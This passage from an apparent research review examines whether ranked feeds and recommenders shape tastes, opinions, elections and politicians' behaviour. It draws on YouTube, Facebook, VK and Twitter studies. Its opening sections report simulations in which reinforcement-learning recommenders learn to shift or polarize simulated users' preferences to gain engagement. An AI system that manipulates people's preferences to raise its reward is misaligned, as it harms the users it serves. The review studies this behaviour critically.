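Software that gets more reward by changing users' interests has an incentive to do so, but it may not learn to act on that incentive. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore define a separate condition for software that exploits tampering. In at least one situation, the software must recommend something that the same training would not have led it to recommend if posts had no effect on people's interests. This condition makes Russell's accusation precise, but it is hard to apply outside a simulation because no platform has a comparison group of users whose interests posts cannot change.

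Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated five users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. A reinforcement learning program made 30 recommendations to one user at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. The strongly left-wing user started with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on each of the other two kinds. Kasirzadeh and Evans also added a rule that an article from the opposing side makes a partisan user more likely to click on articles from her own side, up to a maximum of 75%.

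The program learned to use this rule. With left-wing users, it spent about the first quarter of the session identifying their politics. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on, and in the second half it got clicks by showing them left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The rule did not affect the centrist, who got mostly centrist articles.

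A much cruder program received about as much reward. It recommended articles at random for the first ten, then kept to whichever source had the best record so far. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because repeated training led to the manipulative strategy even though others worked about as well. But the result also suggests that manipulation added little reward, even in a world designed to make it possible. The comparison is imperfect, because the ten random articles include some from the opposing side, which polarize the user by accident.

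In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues went further and tried to measure and prevent such shifts. They represented each simulated user's taste as a point on a circle, and made users in some regions choose less randomly, so that a recommender could get more engagement from them. The users' tastes also drifted towards whatever they expected the feed to satisfy. A recommender that planned for long-term engagement drove users who had started with similar tastes into one small region of the circle. One that counted only immediate engagement had the same effect, but much more weakly.

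Carroll and colleagues then valued the posts users chose by three standards: the users' tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed if the posts had been random. The last is an attempt to approximate the tastes users would have without a recommender.

| Recommender | Value by tastes at the time | Value by original tastes | Value by tastes after random posts |
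|---|---|---|---|
| Counts immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Looks ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Looks ahead, with a penalty for shifting users | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Looking ahead raised engagement by 31%, but the posts users now chose had no value by their original tastes. A company that tracked only engagement would see this as a success, because the usual measures are based on users' current tastes. Adding the penalty prevented most of the damage but gave up 30% of the engagement that looking ahead had achieved. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but few companies would agree.

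In both simulations, the researchers decided in advance that posts change users and that the software can benefit from changing them. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a set-up in which the software would act on this incentive, and that real settings may differ. The simulations are therefore evidence that software can find and exploit such an opportunity when one exists, but not that real people are so easily influenced or that software could detect the effect among millions of posts. Carroll and colleagues also write that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. Russell, a co-author, was thus more cautious in this 2022 paper than he had been on the radio a year earlier.

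Companies had begun to use reinforcement learning in recommenders by then. Carroll and colleagues cite work by YouTube and Meta that significantly improved performance, and Kasirzadeh and Evans name Facebook as a platform that was integrating such systems. However, a recommender can increase engagement either by serving existing tastes better or by changing them, so an increase alone is not enough to tell which happened. Many feeds also still score each post by the immediate reactions it is likely to get, which makes them closer to software that optimizes only for the next click.

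### How people reach extreme channels on YouTube

YouTube has said that its recommendations account for 70% of the time people spend watching. This figure does not measure how much viewing the recommendations cause. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) gives the example of a shopper who looks at winter gloves on Amazon, notices a recommended hat and clicks on it. She might well have searched for a hat anyway, but counting her click as an effect of the recommender assumes that she would not have.

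For the same reason, early research on YouTube is hard to interpret. *Systematic review*, a 2022 literature survey, found seven studies of whether recommendations lead to extremist videos, and six implicated the recommender. One had found extremist material within two clicks of videos made to counter extremism. This is evidence that users were, or at least could be, exposed to such material, but it doesn't show how many people made those clicks or would have stayed away without the recommendations.

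In *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) used a browser extension to log the videos 1,181 Americans watched between July and December 2020 and the recommendations shown beside them. The researchers used lists from academics and anti-extremism groups to identify "extremist" channels, including those of white supremacists, and "alternative" channels, such as Joe Rogan's, which gave a platform to discredited views by presenting them as marginalized.

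Only 15% of participants watched a video from an alternative channel, and 6% watched one from an extremist channel. Just 0.6% of participants accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. People who already subscribed to at least one channel of the same kind accounted for 93% of views of alternative channels and 85% of views of extremist channels. About half of the views of these channels followed a visit to a page outside YouTube, but so did 42% of views of mainstream news.

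Chen and colleagues also defined the "rabbit hole", the popular idea that recommendations lead people step by step to extreme material. They set four conditions and counted how many visits met each in turn.

| Condition, added to those above it | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The user followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
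| The video belonged to a more extreme category than the one before | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The user did not subscribe to the channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The user subscribed to no channel of that kind | 0.01% | 3.0% |

These numbers are small, but 3% of people in five months is not negligible on a service with some 250 million American users. The last two conditions also exclude anyone whose move toward more extreme channels began earlier. Someone who discovered a channel through a recommendation in 2017 and subscribed would appear in the 2020 data as a loyal viewer who already preferred it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that susceptible people may already have been radicalized before 2019, when YouTube changed its recommender to promote less of what it calls borderline content.

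### Bots that stop following the user

If the recommender pushes people towards extremes, someone who follows all its suggestions should end up watching more extreme videos than someone who also makes her own choices. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) tested this with automated accounts in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They took real Americans' viewing histories from a panel that recorded desktop browsing in 2021 and 2022. Four bots watched the same 60 videos as a real user, so that YouTube had the same information about each bot. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in that user's history. The other three followed recommendations by fixed rules. One always chose the top video in the sidebar, one chose a random video from the sidebar, and one chose a random video from the homepage.

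The researchers did this for 125 users, of whom 32 watched almost only centrist news and 93 watched a lot from the far right. Bots that followed recommendations ended up with less partisan videos than the real users had watched. The gap was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right material in a user's history. Another experiment with far-left viewers gave similar results. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that the recommender, if anything, moderates what people watch.

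That conclusion holds for a user who follows recommendations blindly, but real users pick from a list. If a sidebar shows 20 videos and four are from the far right, a bot that picks at random will watch a far-right video one time in five. A user who likes such videos can pick one every time, and the recommender will have supplied all of them. The bots therefore show that recommendations are on average milder than what heavy partisans choose, but they don't show what those partisans would have watched without recommendations, because the real users had a sidebar too.

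Another experiment with bots comes closer to testing control. Bots copied a far-right viewer's history for 30 or 120 videos, then switched to a centrist's. Far-right videos practically disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos of the switch, however long the earlier history. The homepage changed more slowly and still showed a few after 90. If the recommender were built to keep people's tastes extreme, it should have kept offering far-right videos to win them back. It mostly followed the change in politics, as one would expect from a system whose target is engagement. But bots cannot be tempted, and a real person trying to give up such videos might have clicked on one of the few that remained.

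*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system*, a study that also used automated accounts, tested whether recommendations gradually became more extreme and found that they did, but only very slightly. The audit scored videos from −1 (far left) to +1 (far right). As the accounts followed one recommendation after another, the average score rose from 0.77 to 0.79 for the most right-wing accounts and fell from −0.75 to −0.79 for the most left-wing accounts.

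These findings all apply to YouTube after its 2019 changes, which the company said had cut viewing of borderline material through recommendations by half or more. Hosseinmardi and colleagues note that nobody can rebuild the earlier version to test it. Their data also exclude phones, and their bots packed months of viewing into two or three days.

### Whether slanted recommendations change opinions

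Testing whether recommendations change opinions requires human participants, because bots have no opinions. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) recruited 8,883 people for four experiments on a website that resembled YouTube. In three of the experiments, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four real YouTube recommendations, up to a total of five videos. Some participants were shown two recommendations that agreed with the video they had just seen and two that disagreed, while others were shown three that agreed and one that disagreed. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

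The slanted menus changed what people watched. Among conservatives, the share of liberal videos chosen was 12 percentage points lower with slanted menus than with balanced ones, about the difference that random clicking would have produced. Among liberals, it was 6 points higher. Opinions hardly moved, and most effects were indistinguishable from zero in experiments large enough to detect changes of 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two exceptions were in one of the minimum-wage experiments, where slanted menus moved conservatives 0.03 to the right and moved moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05.

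Participants in the fourth experiment could not choose their videos. They watched a sequence that either grew more extreme or stayed equally extreme, and the escalation had no detectable effect on their opinions. Whether the videos were liberal or conservative did have a modest effect on moderates, so people in these experiments could be persuaded.

Russell's argument concerns tastes, meaning what people will click on, rather than opinions. Someone can acquire a taste for furious videos about the minimum wage without changing her view of it. Kasirzadeh and Evans treat preferences, opinions, beliefs and interests as interchangeable, which makes their argument simpler but harder to test. One comparison by Liu and colleagues does bear on tastes. Moderates with balanced menus chose liberal videos equally often whether their first video had been liberal or conservative, so a single video had no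 visible effect on what they wanted to watch next.

A session of 23 minutes is short compared with years of daily use, but Liu and colleagues point out that the median exposure in comparable persuasion studies was under two minutes, and that some of those studies found clear effects. Their point is good evidence against the claim that recommendations radicalize people quickly. It doesn't rule out the gradual change in the toy model above, in which the user must see 20 extreme posts before she likes them as much as moderate ones, and a slower shift could take hundreds.

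### Whether the demand came first

Supporters of the institutional account can explain most of these findings by demand. In their view, people who want extreme videos subscribe to channels that make them, follow links from other sites and get recommendations to match. When they lose interest, the recommendations change. Hosseinmardi and colleagues cite research on the closure of Parler, a social network popular with the American right, which found that its users got conspiracy theories elsewhere instead. Chen and colleagues found that hostility towards women, measured in 2018, strongly predicted what people watched in 2020. Their model predicts 0.4 minutes a week on alternative channels for the least hostile participants and 383 minutes for the most hostile.

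However, the platform may have created that demand. YouTube was more than a decade old by 2018, so a survey from that year cannot show what its users were like before they started watching. The same problem applies to subscriptions and to the accounts that X users followed after the ranked feed introduced them to those accounts.

Demand also affects the supply of videos, through the feedback loop between ranking and uploaders. Liu and colleagues note that experiments like theirs hold supply fixed. On the real platform, a flood of angry videos would change what everyone is offered, including people who had never shown an interest in them. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) studies part of this loop with a mathematical model and with experiments on several hundred people, in which the ranking changed as participants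 used it. It found the effect described in its title. Such a loop can make what people see more extreme even if no individual's tastes change, so it supports the weak-control thesis but not Russell's mechanism.

To find out which came first, researchers would have to follow people from the day they open an account. A platform could randomly give some new users only search and subscriptions, others a recommender that optimizes for immediate engagement, and others one that optimizes for engagement over several months. It would offer all of them the same menu of videos every few months. The menu must be the same because people's choices depend on what is available as well as what they want. The researchers would also need to know what participants read and watched elsewhere, and to keep offering the common menu for some time after moving everyone to the same recommender.

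If recommendations only reflect existing tastes, all these users should keep choosing alike from the common menu, however different their feeds. If recommendations form tastes, the choices of people who had a recommender should drift away from those of people who had none, and the difference should last after the feeds become the same again. If Russell's mechanism is at work, users whose recommender looked ahead should also move furthest, and towards the tastes that are easiest to predict, whether or not those are political. If users of both kinds of recommender moved equally far, feeds would still be changing what people want, but not because of the incentive Russell describes.

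## From effects on individuals to effects on a whole society

Even a study that followed users from the day they joined would compare individuals who live in the same society, but the weak-control thesis is about the society itself. A feed that shifts the average user's opinion by 0.05 standard deviations would shift the country's opinion by the same amount only if everyone used the feed and nobody's response depended on what other people saw.

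### What experiments on individuals leave out

In Meta's experiment, most of the participants' friends kept the ranked feed. An experiment like this measures the direct effect of a feed but misses most of the spillover, which is the effect on people whose own feeds did not change.

In an invented example, a new feed moves a user's opinion by 1 point if nobody else gets it, and each user also moves by half the average movement among her friends. An experiment on a few thousand people scattered across a country finds an effect of about 1 point, because hardly any participant has a friend with the new feed. If the company gives it to everyone, each user moves by 1 point directly, by half a point because her friends moved, by a quarter because their friends moved, and so on:

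total effect = direct effect ÷ (1 − share passed on) = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2 points

The experiment would have found half of the society-wide effect. By the same formula, the pooled effect of 0.027 standard deviations in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge would grow to 0.1 only if people passed on 73% of any change in their attitudes to others, which seems high for feelings about a political party.

The supply of posts stays fixed too, as the supply of videos did in the experiments with slanted menus. Participants who switch to a chronological feed still see posts that people wrote to succeed in a ranked one, so the experiment understates the long-run effect of ranking. Tests of a feed that demotes hostile posts overstate its long-run benefit, because if every user had that feed, some authors would learn to write hostile posts that the software failed to recognize.

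X's algorithm can also influence people through journalists. If they report on whatever spreads on X, people with chronological feeds hear about it on television, and so do people who have never used X. Comparing users with algorithmic feeds to users with chronological feeds cannot detect an influence that reaches both groups equally.

Experiments also leave out other things, which makes them overstate the effect on a whole society. A feed that promotes one party's messages may persuade a few thousand participants, but if the whole country saw that feed, the other party would notice and respond. Volunteers may also use a platform more than most people do, as they did in the Meta study, and an average over users excludes citizens who never open the app.

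Exposure to politics also varies among users. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (Zaman, Couto and Garimella, 2026) draws on lists of followed pages and groups shared by 1,115 Americans. Political posts made up 18% of what these sources published between 2012 and 2023, and people over 55 followed sources with considerably more politics than people under 25 did. If the users who see the most politics are also the most likely to vote, the average effect per vote is larger than the average effect per user. The 18% figure covers the posts users could have seen from these sources, and Facebook's ranking determined which ones they were shown.

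These biases differ in size and direction, so no single correction turns an individual effect into a national one. When an experiment finds a small effect, the national effect could be larger or smaller. Researchers have to measure spillovers directly or compare whole places.

### Facebook's voting message

A Facebook experiment on voting measured spillovers. On 2 November 2010, the day of the American congressional elections, Facebook showed about 60 million adult users a message above their News Feeds. It encouraged them to vote, linked to a list of polling places and had a button marked "I Voted". It also showed up to six photographs of friends who had already pressed the button. About 611,000 other users saw the same message without the photographs, and 613,000 saw no message. Bond, Fariss and colleagues then matched 6.3 million users to public records of who had voted, and reported the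 results in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (2012).

The message with photographs raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points (standard error 0.17), or about one additional voter for every 256 people shown it. The message without photographs had no measurable effect.

The researchers measured the spillover by comparing the friends of people who had seen the message with the friends of people in the control group. They counted two users as close friends if their rate of interaction on Facebook was in the top fifth of all friendships. For each close friend who saw the message, a user was 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote. Showing the message to a user's other Facebook friends had no detectable effect on whether the user voted.

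Because 98% of all users saw the message, people in the control group had almost as many friends who had seen it as everyone else did. Spillover therefore raised turnout about equally in both main groups, so comparing them could not have revealed it.

Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, set out the method for turning such effects into votes. The researchers could search voter records from only 13 states, with about 40% of the country's registered voters, so they divided by 0.40 to estimate a national total:

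votes = effect per user × users who saw the message and matched a voter record ÷ 0.40

For the direct effect in 2010, taking 98% of the 6.3 million matched users, this gives

0.0039 × 6.17 million ÷ 0.40 ≈ 60,000 votes

Bond and colleagues put the spillover from all of a user's close friends at 1.8 percentage points. (They say that users had about ten close friends on average, but 1.8 points implies about eight.) The same formula then gives

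0.018 × 6.17 million ÷ 0.40 ≈ 278,000 votes

By the published estimates, one message on one day produced 60,000 votes directly and about 280,000 through friends. The total of 340,000 is 0.14% of the voting-age population.

Both figures are uncertain. The 95% interval for the direct effect runs from about 0.06 to 0.72 percentage points, or from 9,000 to 112,000 votes. To check the spillover, the researchers repeatedly reshuffled who had received the message, without changing the network or the votes. Any spillover in the reshuffled data is due to chance, and in 95% of cases it fell between −1.3 and +1.2 points. The top of that range corresponds to 185,000 votes, well below the estimate of 280,000, but the true number could be much smaller or larger than the estimate.

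The totals also count only users whose names and birth dates matched a voter record. If all 60 million people who saw the message had responded like the matched ones, the direct effect would have been 234,000 votes. Bond and colleagues do not assume this because unmatched users may have responded differently.

Jones and colleagues repeated the experiment at the 2012 presidential election, when fewer people needed a reminder to vote.

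| | 2010 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect on turnout, percentage points | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Effect per close friend, percentage points | 0.224 | 0.10 |
| Average number of close friends | about 10 | about 5 |
| Direct votes | 60,000 | 90,000 |
| Votes through close friends | 280,000 | 180,000 |
| Total votes | 340,000 | 270,000 |

The 2012 study counted only the top tenth of friendships as close. It measured the direct effect across everyone assigned to the message, including people who did not log in that day. The raw difference in turnout was 0.17 points, which was not statistically significant. The estimate rose to 0.24, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.44, after the researchers adjusted for who had voted in 2010.

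In both years, most of the extra votes came through friends. This is the best evidence that an experiment on individuals can miss most of a platform's effect. But the finding applies to voting, which people see their friends do and can copy the same day. Hostility towards a party may spread less easily, or in other ways.

Neither experiment tested ranking. Facebook's staff decided to show a message, and the software picked the friends' photographs at random. In the 2012 experiment, the News Feed also included stories about friends who had voted. The researchers found that the banner above the feed affected close friends of people who saw it, but they found no such spillover from the stories.

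### Places that adopted a platform early

Researchers can capture spillovers and the reactions of local politicians and newspapers by comparing whole cities or counties. But places with many users also differ in other ways. Their residents may be younger, richer or more interested in politics. Researchers therefore look for an accident, which economists call an instrument, that gave some places more users for reasons unrelated to politics.

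Pavel Durov launched VKontakte in October 2006, soon after graduating from Saint Petersburg State University. He invited students there to join and approved each account himself. The students' friends and relatives at home then signed up, and their home cities still had more users five years later. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) used the number of Durov's fellow students from each of 625 Russian cities as an instrument for VKontakte use. It compared cities that had sent similar numbers of students to the university a few years earlier or later, so that a city's general ties to Saint Petersburg would not distort the result.

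In December 2011, protests broke out over fraud in Russia's parliamentary elections. The study found that a 10% increase in a city's VK users raised the probability of a protest there by 4.6 percentage points and the number of protesters by 19%. VK use in 2011 did not predict protests in the same cities before VK existed, which makes it less likely that cities with more users were simply more rebellious.

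Cities with more VK users gave pro-government parties and candidates more votes, which suggests that VK did not turn people against the government. Enikolopov and colleagues also found no evidence of greater polarization. They conclude that VK mainly made it easier for people who were already dissatisfied to organize. Its effect on protests grew with city size, and protests were rarer where users were split between VK and Facebook and so could not all reach one another. News of the fraud circulated on both networks, so a lack of information would not explain why protests were rarer in those cities.

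The study's main weakness came to light later. Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova (2023), in *Online Corrigendum to “Social Media and Protest Participation”*, reported that the coordinates of 58 cities were wrong. The mistake affected two control variables, each city's distance from Moscow and from Saint Petersburg. An instrument gives an estimate by division:

effect of VK users on protest = effect of Durov's fellow students on protest ÷ their effect on the number of VK users

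With the corrected distances, the numerator stayed close to its earlier value, at 0.059, but the denominator fell from 0.132 to 0.029. This raised the quotient from about 0.45 to 2.06, which would mean that 10% more users increased the probability of a protest by about 20 percentage points. The standard error was 2.5, so the data were compatible with almost any effect, including none.

Enikolopov and colleagues call this a technical problem, because the two corrected distances have a correlation of 0.98 and a regression has trouble separating their effects. They prefer to control for driving distances because students probably travelled by road. This restores the denominator to 0.142, and they report that their conclusions do not change. If the numerator stayed near 0.059, 10% more users would again raise the probability of a protest by about 4 points.

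Their explanation is plausible, since using only one of the two original distances also restores most of the instrument's strength. Their check of adding random noise to one distance is less reassuring, because a noisy control removes less of any bias related to distance. A simple comparison of cities, without the instrument, also implies an effect of only about 0.6 points. The study supports the claim that VK helped people to protest, but its estimate of the effect's size is fragile.

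In March 2007, Twitter promoted itself at South by Southwest, an annual music, film and technology festival in Austin, Texas. American counties where more of the festival's followers joined Twitter that month had more users for years afterwards. *The Effect of Social Media on Elections* (Fujiwara, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) uses these early users as an instrument for Twitter use, and controls for followers who had joined before the festival and were presumably just as interested in it.

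Fujiwara and colleagues found that 10% more Twitter users in a county lowered Donald Trump's share of the vote by about 0.2 percentage points in both 2016 and 2020. Their instrument for Twitter use did not predict election results before Twitter existed, going back to 1924. Effects on earlier presidential elections and on races for Congress were small or indistinguishable from zero. Independents and moderates accounted for most of the shift. The researchers suggest that these voters saw a lot of criticism of Trump, since tweets about him were 70% more likely to lean Democratic than Republican.

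The main threat to this finding is that the festival's visitors may have come from places that would have turned against Trump anyway. People who flew to Austin for a technology festival in 2007 probably lived near other educated, urban professionals, who may have disliked Trump more than they disliked earlier Republicans. Neither the results from before 2016 nor the lack of an effect on Congress can rule this out, because a specific dislike of Trump would produce the same pattern. Controls for education, age and local industry reduce the concern. The variation is also limited, since only 155 of 3,065 counties had a follower who joined that March. Users' locations come from profiles collected in 2019, by which time some people had surely moved.

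Research on mobile internet is even less specific to social media. Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya studied how mobile internet relates to trust in government, and Fujiwara and colleagues cite their work as evidence that mobile internet has political effects. But a phone with an internet connection also brings news sites, video, messaging and search. Enikolopov and colleagues raise the same problem about research on broadband, which cannot separate the effects of online newspapers, email and social networks.

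### Access to a platform and the ranking of its feed

The studies of VK and Twitter compare places with more and fewer users, so they measure the effect of access to a platform. Even with a chronological feed, a platform lets people find one another, send messages and read what strangers write. VK most likely increased protests by letting people agree on where and when to meet, which requires no ranking. Twitter did not make a ranked feed its default until 2016, nine years after the festival that gave some counties more users.

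Deactivation experiments, in which researchers ask randomly chosen people to leave a platform for a few weeks, have the same limitation. Fujiwara and colleagues cite two from 2020, by Allcott and colleagues and by Mosquera and colleagues. People who deactivated Facebook changed in many ways, including on some measures of political polarization. But they gave up their friends' posts, groups, advertisements and news along with the ranking, and gained free time. If leaving Facebook makes someone less hostile to the other party, any of these changes could be the reason. These experiments also share the weakness of other experiments on individuals, because the participants' friends stay on Facebook and keep talking to them.

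Access to a platform can therefore have a large effect even if ranking has a small one. The effect of access still matters to the wider dispute because it shows that a platform can change how a population votes and protests. This is consistent with the institutional account, since telephones and leaflets also helped people organize.

These effects run in different political directions, which is a problem for the view that platforms steer politics one way. VK increased both protests against the government and votes for it. Access to Twitter moved American voters away from Trump in 2016 and 2020, while X's ranked feed moved users in a conservative direction in 2023. The Twitter and X findings can both be true, since they come from different comparisons and the company had changed owners. But anyone who claims that platforms steer politics has to specify which feature pushes people in which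 direction, and under whose management.

### Polarization in simulated networks

Researchers cannot run the same society twice, with and without ranked feeds, but they can do so in a simulation with artificial people. Larooij and Törnberg built a simulated social network in which a polarized structure arose without a ranking algorithm. Their result counts against the idea that polarization requires ranking, but it cannot show how much ranking adds to polarization where both exist.

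*Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model of Opinion* (Araújo, 2026) shows that how far to trust such results depends on how the simulated people react to one another. Araújo simulated 200 people whose opinions ranged from −1 to 1 and who influenced one another face to face and online. He compared a neutral platform, which ignored opinions when choosing what to show, with one that favoured similar opinions and one that favoured controversy.

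In the model's first version, people moved towards opinions close to their own and ignored the rest. The neutral platform reduced divisions, while the platform that favoured similar opinions preserved echo chambers. Araújo then added a rule that very distant opinions repel people. With this rule, the neutral platform instead drove everyone to the extremes. The platform that favoured similar opinions polarized people most slowly because it kept opponents apart.

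The model's equations explain the reversal. Suppose people have already formed two equal camps, at −0.5 and +0.5. The neutral platform takes half of each person's posts from the other camp. With Araújo's settings, the platform that favours similarity takes

e⁻⁴ ÷ (1 + e⁻⁴) ≈ 1.8%

The camps move apart at a speed proportional to this share, so at that point the neutral platform polarizes people about 28 times as fast.

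Araújo's model can lead to opposite policy recommendations, depending on whether people move away from opinions far from their own. The evidence on this is mixed. Araújo cites studies of real social networks that support the idea and laboratory experiments that found little sign of it.

Another problem with simulations is that several mechanisms can produce the same result. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field and groups models of polarization by mechanism. In some models, people move away from those they disagree with. In others, people accept arguments more readily if they already agree with the conclusion, or an algorithm selects whom they hear from. Even if a model's results resemble America in 2026, we can't tell from the resemblance which of these mechanisms operated there. According to the review, work to connect such models more closely to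 data is still in progress.

A simulation can show that, under its stated rules, a proposed cause is enough to produce an effect or is not needed to produce it. It becomes evidence about a real country's feeds only if researchers set its rules from separate data and test its predictions on events they did not use to build it. An experiment like Facebook's could measure one of the missing numbers, such as how much of a change people pass on to their friends.

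### Whether a small shift changes an election

Bond and colleagues point out that George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. Could a message like Facebook's have reversed such a result? Extra voters help a candidate only if they favour her:

change in margin = extra votes × (share for her − share for her opponent)

In a state with 12 million adults, the message would add about 17,000 voters if it brought an extra 0.14% of adults to the polls, as in 2010. A candidate trailing by 537 votes would then win if the extra voters favoured her by 52% to 48%. Without spillovers, the message would add only about 3,000 voters, and she would need 59% of them. If she trailed by 100,000 votes, she would lose in both cases, even if every extra voter supported her.

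A feed could also change an election by persuading people who would vote anyway. The following calculation uses an invented state with 5 million voters, and rests on these assumptions:

- Everyone votes for one of two candidates, A or B, and the feed does not affect turnout.
- 40% of voters use the feed. Their preferences follow a bell curve, with half on each side.
- The feed shifts all its users' opinions by 0.05 standard deviations towards A's positions.
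- Users do not influence anyone else.

When the dividing line is near the middle of a bell curve, a shift of 0.05 standard deviations moves about 0.4 × 0.05 = 2% of people across it. If opinions translate fully into votes, 2% of the 2 million users, or 40,000 people, switch from B to A. Each switch takes a vote from B and gives one to A, so the margin changes by 80,000 votes.

However, changes in opinion may not fully carry over into votes. X's ranked feed changed views on policy and current events by more than 0.05 standard deviations without a detectable change in partisanship. The table also shows what happens if only a tenth of the shift in opinion reaches people's choice of candidate, and if B's campaign then wins back half of those voters.

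| Assumption | Voters who switch | Change in margin | A was losing by 5,000 | A was losing by 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinions translate fully into votes | 40,000 | 80,000 | A wins | A wins |
| A tenth of the shift affects votes | 4,000 | 8,000 | A wins | B wins |
| A tenth, and B wins back half | 2,000 | 4,000 | B wins | B wins |

Whether the same shift in opinion would decide both elections, one or neither depends on numbers that the feed experiments did not measure and that have to be assumed. The estimate by Fujiwara and colleagues needs one fewer assumption because it is based on actual votes. In this state, their estimated effect of 0.2 percentage points would mean 10,000 people voting differently, which would change the margin by 20,000 votes. However, they estimated the effect of a 10% increase in Twitter users, not a change in how posts are ranked.

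Most elections are not this close. Suppose A's party contests 100 such races, and without the feed its margins would be spread evenly between a 10-point defeat and a 10-point victory. A change of 80,000 votes, or 1.6 points, would reverse about eight results, and a change of 8,000 would reverse one at most. Eight seats could decide control of a closely divided legislature, but one party would gain all eight only if the feed favoured it everywhere. If the feed favoured A's party in half the districts and B's in the other half, each would gain about four seats from the other, and the balance of power would barely change.

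## Whether governments respond to citizens or to what feeds make visible

A feed could change what governments do without changing who wins elections, if officials use it between elections to judge what citizens want. Responsiveness is the degree to which officials' decisions change when citizens' wishes change. If the weak-control thesis is right, officials now respond partly to the wishes that a ranking algorithm makes visible, which most citizens may not share.

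Suppose a town council is considering a cycle lane that 60% of residents support. Opponents write angrier posts, which draw more comments, so the algorithm ranks those posts higher, until 80% of the posts councillors see about the lane are hostile. The councillors conclude that the town is against the lane, start criticizing it in meetings and vote it down. Each of the four steps, from the algorithm's ranking to the councillors' beliefs, statements and votes, needs its own test.

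| Link | Test | Result that would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking changes which opinions are visible | Compare the opinions that the same users see under two ordering rules | The mix of opinions is the same under both |
| Officials read visible opinion as public opinion | Ask officials what their constituents think, and compare the answers with polls | Officials' estimates match the polls whatever their feeds show |
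| Officials change what they say | Compare speeches and posts before and after a change in ranking, with a comparison group | Officials say the same things as the comparison group |
| Officials change what they decide | Do the same with votes, budgets and rules | Decisions are the same as in the comparison group |

If each of the last three links passed on half the distortion it received, only an eighth of the distortion created by the first link would reach the decision. Officials can also skip the second link. A councillor may know that her feed is unrepresentative and respond to it anyway, because the angriest residents are the ones who will campaign against her.

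The first link has the best support. X's ranked feed, for example, gave more space to political activists and much less to news organizations than its chronological feed did. Evidence on the other links is thinner, and much of it does not involve ranking.

### Whom members of Congress follow

In *Who Leads?*, Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019) examined whether American legislators lead or follow the public in choosing issues to discuss. They collected about 650,000 tweets that members of Congress sent in 2013 and 2014, along with tweets from a random sample of American users, followers of major news outlets, and supporters of each party. Supporters of a party were users who followed at least three of its members of Congress and none of the other party's. The researchers used software to sort the tweets into topics and kept 46 on political issues, such as gun violence and the minimum wage.

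They then estimated how well each group's past attention predicted every other group's attention:

a group's attention to an issue today = a constant for that issue + the sum, over all groups and the past seven days, of (coefficient × that group's attention on that day)

The model included 36 large news outlets as a separate group, so that legislators would not appear to follow the public when both were following the news. The table gives the model's predictions for an issue that nobody discusses until one group devotes 10% of its attention to it for a day. The figures are the percentage points of attention that legislators add over the next 15 days.

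| Group that raises the issue | Democrats in Congress | Republicans in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Their own party's supporters | about 3 | about 3 |
| People who follow major news outlets | 2.25 | about 1.75 |
| Random sample of American users | 2 | 1.5 |

Legislators had less influence in the other direction. When Republicans in Congress raised an issue in the same way, their supporters added only 1.25 points. However, legislators make shifts this large more often because they discuss politics much more than the public does. The public rarely moves 10% of its attention to any political issue.

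Legislators therefore seem to respond most to a committed minority, as the weak-control thesis predicts. But these tweets predate Twitter's ranked feed, so ranking cannot have caused the pattern. Legislators rely on their party's supporters to win primaries, and had reason to listen to them long before Twitter existed. Ranking could since have strengthened this habit by making supporters more visible, but this study cannot show whether it did.

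Barberá and colleagues call their analysis descriptive rather than causal. If a court ruling comes out in the evening, supporters may tweet about it that night and legislators' offices the next morning, so the supporters will appear to lead although both groups are reacting to the court. The study also measures attention rather than decisions, and a senator can discuss guns more often because her supporters do but still vote as she would have anyway. On the second link, Barberá and colleagues cite surveys in which politicians said they gave social media messages less weight than other communications from constituents.

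### What European parties told Facebook

In 2018, Facebook began ranking posts by its Meaningful Social Interactions score. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2021, citing internal documents that Frances Haugen had disclosed, that political parties in Europe had told Facebook's staff the new ranking rewarded attacks on opponents. The parties said it had pushed them towards negative messages and even different policy positions. One party in Poland estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80%.

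This testimony bears directly on the third link, because it concerns a change in ranking and a change in what politicians said. It also suggests that the second link is unnecessary, since the parties only needed to see that angry posts reached more people, whether or not they believed that angry comments represented the public.

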